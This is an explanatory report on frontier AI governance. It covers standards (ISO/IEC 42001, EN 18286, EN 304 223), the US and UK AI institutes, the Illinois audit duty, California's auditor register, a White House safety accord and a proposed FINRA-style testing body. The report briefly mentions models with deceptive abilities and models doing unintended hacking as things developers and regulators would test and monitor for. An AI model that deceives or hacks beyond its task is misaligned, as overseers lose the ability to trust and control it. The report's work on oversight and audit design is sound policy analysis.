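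### SB 53's reference to standards, and what ISO/IEC 42001 covers

SB 53 requires much less than the European system. A large developer's safety framework must describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't name specific standards or practices, and it gives no presumption of compliance to a developer that uses them. A developer could probably comply by naming one general standard and briefly explaining how it applies that standard. The state could penalise the developer if the explanation were false.

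*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence because they have much of the technical knowledge. Government bodies then check their claims. According to the report, California still has choices to make, including how detailed the frameworks should be. Requiring more detail would put more pressure on standards bodies, because developers would need better documents to refer to.

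The obvious international standard to name is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published in December 2023. It describes an AI management system in which a company sets a policy, assigns responsibility to particular people, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside certifier can then check that the company does this. Amazon's cloud business announced its certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. Both announcements came before California passed SB 53, so the law was not the reason either company got certified.

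An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is little evidence of how well a developer manages the risks that SB 53 defines as catastrophic. A certified developer has a procedure for assessing its models, but the standard doesn't include a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. It also doesn't specify a level of danger at which the developer must stop, or how well the developer must protect model weights against state hackers, so two developers with the same certificate could release models with very different safeguards.

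The Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001 was insufficient to satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, even for ordinary high-risk systems, because the standard and the act have fundamentally different aims and concepts of risk. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, normally on an organisation's objectives, while the act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A late product launch, for example, is a risk in ISO's sense but not in the act's, because it doesn't harm anyone's health or rights. CEN and CENELEC usually prefer to adopt international standards, but because of this mismatch they had to write EN 18286 instead.

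### The American and British institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the US Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, could write something more specific. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. It also has voluntary testing agreements with developers, under which it shares its findings with them.

In February 2026 CAISI started an initiative on standards for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. It aims to help companies agree on how agents can work together securely. No law on frontier developers required the initiative, and companies can ignore any resulting standard. But SB 53 could put some indirect pressure on developers to adopt such a standard, because readers of a developer's framework could see if it was missing.

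CAISI has little power to make anyone use its work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that it has about $15 million in funding for the year and that neither federal officials nor developers are legally required to listen to it. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, the part of its website on the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Fable or Mythos days before the June order that took both offline, but to have had little influence on the decision.

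Bills in Congress would strengthen CAISI somewhat. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its existing tasks into law, authorise $20 million for it and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license private organisations that audit developers. Establishing CAISI in law would make it harder to abolish, but developers could still ignore its advice under the AI Security and Innovation Act.

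Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. Like CAISI, it has no regulatory powers, but it has more visible influence on developers. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none from CAISI.

On 12 October 2026 AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which gives its view of the emerging challenges for organisations that build frontier models. Such advice is not binding, but one set of British government recommendations on AI has already become a formal standard. In January 2025 the government published a voluntary code on AI cybersecurity, with 13 principles organised by stage of a system's life, from design to retirement, and said it would submit the code to ETSI, the European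 telecommunications standards body. ETSI issued a technical specification that spring and a European standard, EN 304 223, within a year.

Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes the resulting standard, which also has 13 principles and the same five stages. The standard covers generative AI and is meant for sellers, integrators and operators of AI systems, so both Anthropic and a cloud provider that sells access to Claude could use it. AISI's advice could become a standard in the same way. But testing a model for dangerous abilities would be harder to standardise than security, because security professionals already agreed on many of the 13 principles.

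EN 304 223 came from a voluntary code for everyone who builds or runs AI systems, not from a law on developers. But it shows how quickly a standards body can work when a government gives it a nearly finished text instead of asking it to write one.

### Have developers' own rules reached a standard?

Standards bodies could also take their text from developers. The Frontier Model Forum is the most likely source, because it publishes documents that describe common practice. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* covers how to assess whether a model could help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or some kinds of advanced autonomous behaviour. The document presents itself as a view of the whole field rather than of one company's methods. Under SB 53, a developer could cite it as industry best practice.

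A large developer looking for something to name in its framework would have roughly these choices:

| Document | Who wrote it | What it covers | Does it set limits on dangerous abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | A company's procedures for managing AI | No |
| EN 18286 | CEN and CENELEC | Quality management for providers of AI systems | No |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI, from a British code | Baseline security over a system's life | No |
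| *Frontier Capability Assessments* | Frontier Model Forum | How companies test for dangerous abilities | No, it describes practice |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Experts appointed by the Commission, after consultation | Severe risks from the most powerful models | Developers must set their own |

The threshold for dangerous abilities, around which Anthropic built its framework of September 2023, has spread further from the developers than any other idea. In August 2024 METR found thresholds in every company policy it studied. By then, signatories to the Seoul commitments had already agreed to set them. The EU's Code followed in July 2025 and SB 53 that September, and METR's December 2025 edition compares the companies' policies with both. The order of the dates, the distinctive content and the link through the Seoul commitments support the view that the idea spread from company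 policies to the Code and SB 53.

Developers' frameworks and Forum documents have influenced a code and a statute, but no provision in a public draft standard can be traced to them. The simplest explanation is that JTC 21 has been writing about high-risk systems such as hiring software, for which a threshold for help with bioweapons would be irrelevant. Some borrowing may also be hidden, because the committee's working papers aren't public and readers normally have to buy the full text of a draft.

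If the Commission requests standards for general-purpose models after its trial of the Code, those standards will probably include such thresholds. Companies invented the thresholds, which would then have passed through a voluntary pledge, a code and a standards committee before regulators treated meeting them as proof of compliance. Edelman found a similar pattern in employment law.

### Who sits on the committee

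Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, objects that large companies dominate the committee that writes the AI Act's standards. Its complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry. It wants CEN and CENELEC to publish the experts' affiliations, consultants to name their clients, and the public to have access to minutes and working documents.

Figures on the committee's membership conflict. In January 2025 the group reported that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. Two months later, a task group of the committee launched a questionnaire. The Commission cites its results, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The figures could both be accurate if some consultants described themselves as independent. If those consultants were 15% of the members, for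 example, counting them as independents would cut the corporate share from 55% to 40%. The questionnaire's results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't see how many people answered or how it defined "independent".

The Commission couldn't answer the question either. It told the Ombudsman that it has no official statistics and that the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The committee's code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal, without consent, who said what or who they work for.

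The Commission defends the companies' involvement by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the result. It rejects applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. This is a good argument against excluding companies, but not against disclosure, since a Microsoft engineer could contribute the same expertise with her employer named. The Commission also defends secrecy on the grounds that publishing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from standards, but that reason doesn't apply to a list of employers.

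Groups other than companies also lead some of the work in JTC 21. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. A trade union official chairs the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. The European Commission (2025) says that organisations concerned with fundamental rights take part much more than they do under other product safety laws.

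The EU gives the four officially recognised groups for small firms, consumers, unions and the environment only about €4.2 million a year between them, to cover standards of every kind, from toys to machinery. The Commission accepts that the length of the process and the cost of taking part are still among their main difficulties. A large company can assign an engineer to one draft for two years, and the person who attends every meeting usually has the most influence on the wording.

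On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request came after EN 18286 but probably before most of the other standards, so it could still affect how the committee finishes them.

If standards bodies take up frontier models, they will find it harder to get expertise from outside the companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes the science of measuring AI safety as still relatively immature, and the companies control access to the models people could use to improve it. Governments can hire capable testers, as AISI and CAISI have done, but such people often change employers. Since Carnegie's report on SB 53, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has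 joined the California office that receives developers' incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The report lists these moves, but the public cannot find the same information about the members of JTC 21.

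## Audit duties and the new bodies that approve auditors

From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire outside auditors each year, although few people outside the AI companies can judge how well a developer manages a frontier model. No Illinois official will approve these auditors. California decided in September 2026 to register AI auditors, but it doesn't require frontier developers to use one. In Washington, six companies have promised outside checks on their controls, and the White House has considered an industry regulator that would test models itself.

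### From a duty to a regulator of auditors

Financial auditing shows how one such duty can lead to several more rules. In the 1930s Congress required companies that sold shares to the public to have independent accountants check their accounts. This guaranteed accountants a market, and their profession wrote most of the auditing standards and largely supervised itself. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, after its auditor had approved misleading accounts. The next year Congress created a board to register and inspect the auditors of public companies.

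When a law requires audits, companies need auditors, and the auditors need shared criteria. Otherwise two of them could reach opposite conclusions about the same company. Once a clean report is valuable, some firms will sell one without a rigorous audit, so someone has to decide who may do the work. These steps took almost 70 years for company accounts. For frontier AI, lawmakers in different places are working on all of them at once.

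### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), although Latham & Watkins gives the date as 7 July. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires yearly audits from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 becomes "large" on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty starts on 1 April that year.

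The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, and false statements about risk. The duty to report incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't strictly have to check it. But the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and a careful auditor would look at some real incidents.

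Auditors must have "demonstrated competence", which includes having employed or contracted with experts in the safety of frontier models. A large accounting firm could therefore qualify without many such experts on its permanent staff. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards are well established for company accounts, but frontier AI has no equivalent.

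Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, so neither could audit it. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether an accounting firm that also sells tax advice to a developer could audit that developer.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state has a right only to the redacted version. (Another clause exempts unredacted copies in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some.)

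A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A critical report carries no penalty itself, but the attorney general could use it as evidence that the developer had broken its own framework.

The audit clause closely follows one in the vetoed SB 1047, including the requirement to assess how senior staff ensure that employees and contractors comply. Lawmakers in California and New York then dropped compulsory outside evaluations from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, CSIS found. Both laws still require a large developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors and to summarise how far they were involved in assessing each new model. A developer could arguably comply by stating that it used none.

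### California registers auditors without requiring audits

Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported. The first, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

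An auditor registers by giving the agency its contact details, its certifications, the California laws under which it works and a written procedure that specifies its standards. The bill doesn't require the agency to test the auditor's competence before registering it, and the agency's website must state that registration isn't an endorsement, so registration doesn't yet amount to approval. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, and it may adopt further professional standards, so the register could become more selective.

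The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois:

- The auditor can't have a financial, business, employment or other relationship with the company that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.
- It can't evaluate its own work, such as a control that it designed or operated for the company.
- Individual auditors can't look for or accept a job at the company while they are working on the audit.
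- The audit firm can't assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months.

An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company they audited for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version lets them start as soon as the audit is over. This is a significant concession because people often move between developers and the organisations that assess them.

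Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of the independence rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This may help large accounting firms compete with specialist AI testers, as may the registration fee. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version of the register at $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered that cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, a much greater burden for a laboratory with ten employees than for an international accounting firm. The enacted register may cost less to run.

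The second law, SB 813, concerns voluntary assessments and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, it establishes "independent verification organizations", which must have suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. The state will also convene working groups to help identify safety standards.

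The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the version of the bill that legislators considered in July, which would have created a seven-member commission to write one standard for legal compliance and a stricter one for systems that go well beyond it. Two seats were for businesses that develop or deploy AI, one large and one small. Amazon or Nvidia could have competed for the large-business seat, but no seat was specifically for a cloud or chip company. The legislature probably dropped the commission, because McNerney's office doesn't mention it in describing the signed law, which puts the Government Operations Agency in charge. However, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a bill tracker's summary, still described the commission in mid-September.

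Neither law requires OpenAI or Anthropic to hire an auditor. The register might still affect audits for Illinois, because the two states' rules on safety frameworks are nearly identical. An auditor who checks Anthropic's controls for Illinois is also checking controls that Anthropic needs under SB 53, so the auditor would arguably have to register in California. This is uncertain because AB 1405 also protects audits required by statutes that take effect before its own rules do, and the Illinois audits begin a year earlier.

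AB 1405 is a weak example of a rule spreading from frontier developers to auditors. It was already before the state senate in August 2025, a month before Newsom signed SB 53 and almost a year before Illinois acted. The legislature's summaries of the early drafts refer to high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies, and only those of later drafts refer to SB 53. Frontier AI probably made the bill more urgent, but its sponsors had already decided that AI auditors in general needed rules.

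### One White House document with two names

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a two-page commitment with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The White House posted it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", while Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both names refer to the same document. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which uses the first name, and the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, which uses the second, quote the same sentences.

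The companies agreed to four layers of oversight. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team will check that this monitoring works. The company will also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same controls, and an independent board committee will oversee all of this.

The accord's commitment to an outside auditor is much looser than the duty in Illinois. It doesn't set a schedule, define independence or require a company to publish the findings. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which might supply some of this detail. They also accepted that turning the commitments into law may make sense. But the accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump,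 Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Nvidia made commitments about its models but none about its chips or the developers who buy them. The accord refers to companies that are "training and deploying frontier models", and all four layers deal with how models behave, so for Nvidia they would apply to Nemotron. Nvidia's earlier White House and Seoul commitments were also limited to its models. Amazon and Microsoft, which run the two largest clouds, didn't sign the accord.

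Two weeks later, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but said that it left other questions unanswered. By early December, there was no public sign that the companies' meetings had produced a standard or that any company had commissioned an audit because of the accord.

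### A regulator modelled on FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by their fees. It writes rules for them, which a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), must approve. Almost every firm that sells securities to the public has to join FINRA.

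The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes how the AI version would work. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the process had been shown to work, developers would have to go through the body's review before releasing a model in the United States. The paper's three writers include the National Security Agency's former chief AI officer and NIST's former chief AI adviser.

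Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The September accord didn't create such a body.

Much about the body is undecided, including how to fund it and whether developers could refuse it access to a model. If it closely followed FINRA's model, it would write its own rules and the SEC would supervise it. The Council's writers think a body that reports to the SEC could be reasonable. They would split its work, though, so that AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment but not for the people who define "safe".

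The proposal covers companies that release frontier models. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia could become members because they build models, but CoreWeave, which only rents out chips, would have nothing to submit. A compulsory version would still affect cloud providers. If Anthropic needed the body's review before releasing a new Claude in the United States, Amazon would have to confirm the review had taken place before offering the model to American customers. The large cloud providers removed Fable within hours of the government's order in June, so they would probably be just as careful about offering a model that had not been reviewed.

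The schemes fit together poorly so far:

| Scheme | Outside check on frontier developers | Who decides who may do the checking | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly compliance audit | The developer, within the act's rules | 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | None required | A state agency keeps the register | 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary assessment | A framework under the same agency | 2027 |
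| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator, with no schedule | The company | Signed September 2026 |
| FINRA-style body | Tests before release | The body would do the tests | Proposal only |

### Following one audit

Suppose a developer in San Francisco trains on rented chips and hires an accounting firm for its 2028 Illinois audit. The firm first confirms that neither it nor the developer has a financial interest in the other. It then reads the developer's unredacted framework, probably in the developer's offices, because the act allows the developer to restrict copying and note-taking. Finally, it picks out promises in the framework that it can check.

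An auditor can check some commitments in a developer's framework using only the developer's own evidence. If the framework gives a safety committee the power to delay a release, the auditor can read the committee's minutes and interview its members. If the developer has promised to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, the auditor can ask for the results and compare their dates with the release date.

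To check security, the auditor needs records from the cloud host. The developer might promise in its framework that only 60 named employees can access unreleased weights. It can show which of its own accounts have permission, but only the host has logs of which host technicians entered the server room or used an administrator's account.

An auditor would normally check a random sample of these entries. If 5% of them had no valid reason, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one. If only one entry in 1,000 was improper, the chance would fall to about 6%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find careless habits, but it would probably miss a single improper entry, even if that entry recorded the theft of a model.

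The host's records also help if the framework promises new tests whenever training passes a certain amount of compute. The auditor can compare the compute the developer reports with the chips and hours on the host's bill. But the bill shows only the maximum compute the developer could have used, so it can expose overreporting more easily than underreporting, and a developer that wanted to avoid a test would underreport.

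The Illinois act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary", but its penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so Illinois could not fine Amazon for declining to hand over its logs. The host might instead offer a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant describes and tests a service company's general controls so that its customers don't each have to inspect it. Such a report could show that the host usually reviews who enters its buildings, but probably not who went near the machines that held this developer's weights.

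The auditor could then record the missing evidence as a limitation. Under California's register, a covered audit report will have to describe material gaps in the evidence or access available to the auditor. In Illinois, the report must cover the audit's methods and the information reviewed, so a reader might notice the gap. The Illinois act also calls for an assessment of the controls over the developer's contractors. A cloud host is arguably a contractor, although the act never mentions hosts.

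A sensible developer would therefore negotiate a right to the host's logs before 2028. If several did, the large clouds might find it cheaper to cover the storage of model weights in their standard reports, and the Illinois audit duty would then have changed their paperwork wherever they operate. No public contract yet shows this happening. Developers that own their data centres, such as xAI, already have the logs. Their auditors don't need a host's consent, but they also have no independent record to compare with the developer's.

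### Who pays, who is qualified and what counts as a pass

Developers will choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. The Council compares such arrangements with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. The pressure could be severe because there are very few large frontier developers. If six developers shared three auditors equally, each auditor would have two clients and would risk losing half of its frontier audit business by upsetting one.

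Illinois forbids audit fees that depend on the result, but it lets a developer hire a different auditor the following year. American law on company accounts goes further by making a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. Under the White House accord, such a committee receives the auditor's reports but doesn't control the appointment. FINRA tries to limit industry influence by having public governors outnumber industry representatives on its board. The Council paper still warns that the public members' interests can drift towards the industry's.

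Qualified auditors are also scarce, since much of the expertise in testing frontier models has moved into private companies. The shortage is eased by the small number of developers, which means Illinois will need perhaps a dozen audits a year at most. But independence rules shrink the supply further by excluding people who have just left the developer, who often know its systems best. California's enacted rule is a fair compromise. It excludes a former employee for a year only if she had a material role in the subject of the audit, so an engineer who had worked on an unrelated product could take part.

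The lack of settled criteria is harder to fix. The Council's writers say that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, and that a certificate can be out of date as soon as the model changes. This is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe, but a weaker one to the Illinois audit, in which the auditor mostly checks whether a developer did what it promised in its framework. An auditor can check whether a test took place without knowing how well it predicts a disaster. But a developer with a vague framework could get a clean report for doing very little.

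Anthropic has proposed a different kind of review that would address this weakness. Under its June 2026 plan, quoted in the committee's analysis of SB 813, outside evaluators would test a developer's most capable models, read the developer's unredacted risk report, and publish any disagreement with the report's conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants regulators to be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail, as they can with aircraft. Both ideas depend much more on tests that experts accept than the Illinois audit does.

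Carnegie's report on SB 53 favours building that expertise while the laws are already in force. It recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It also gives government bodies the job of verifying companies' claims. Under the Illinois act, a private firm does most of the checking and the state can demand only a redacted report, so officials may not see the evidence they need to judge the auditor's work.
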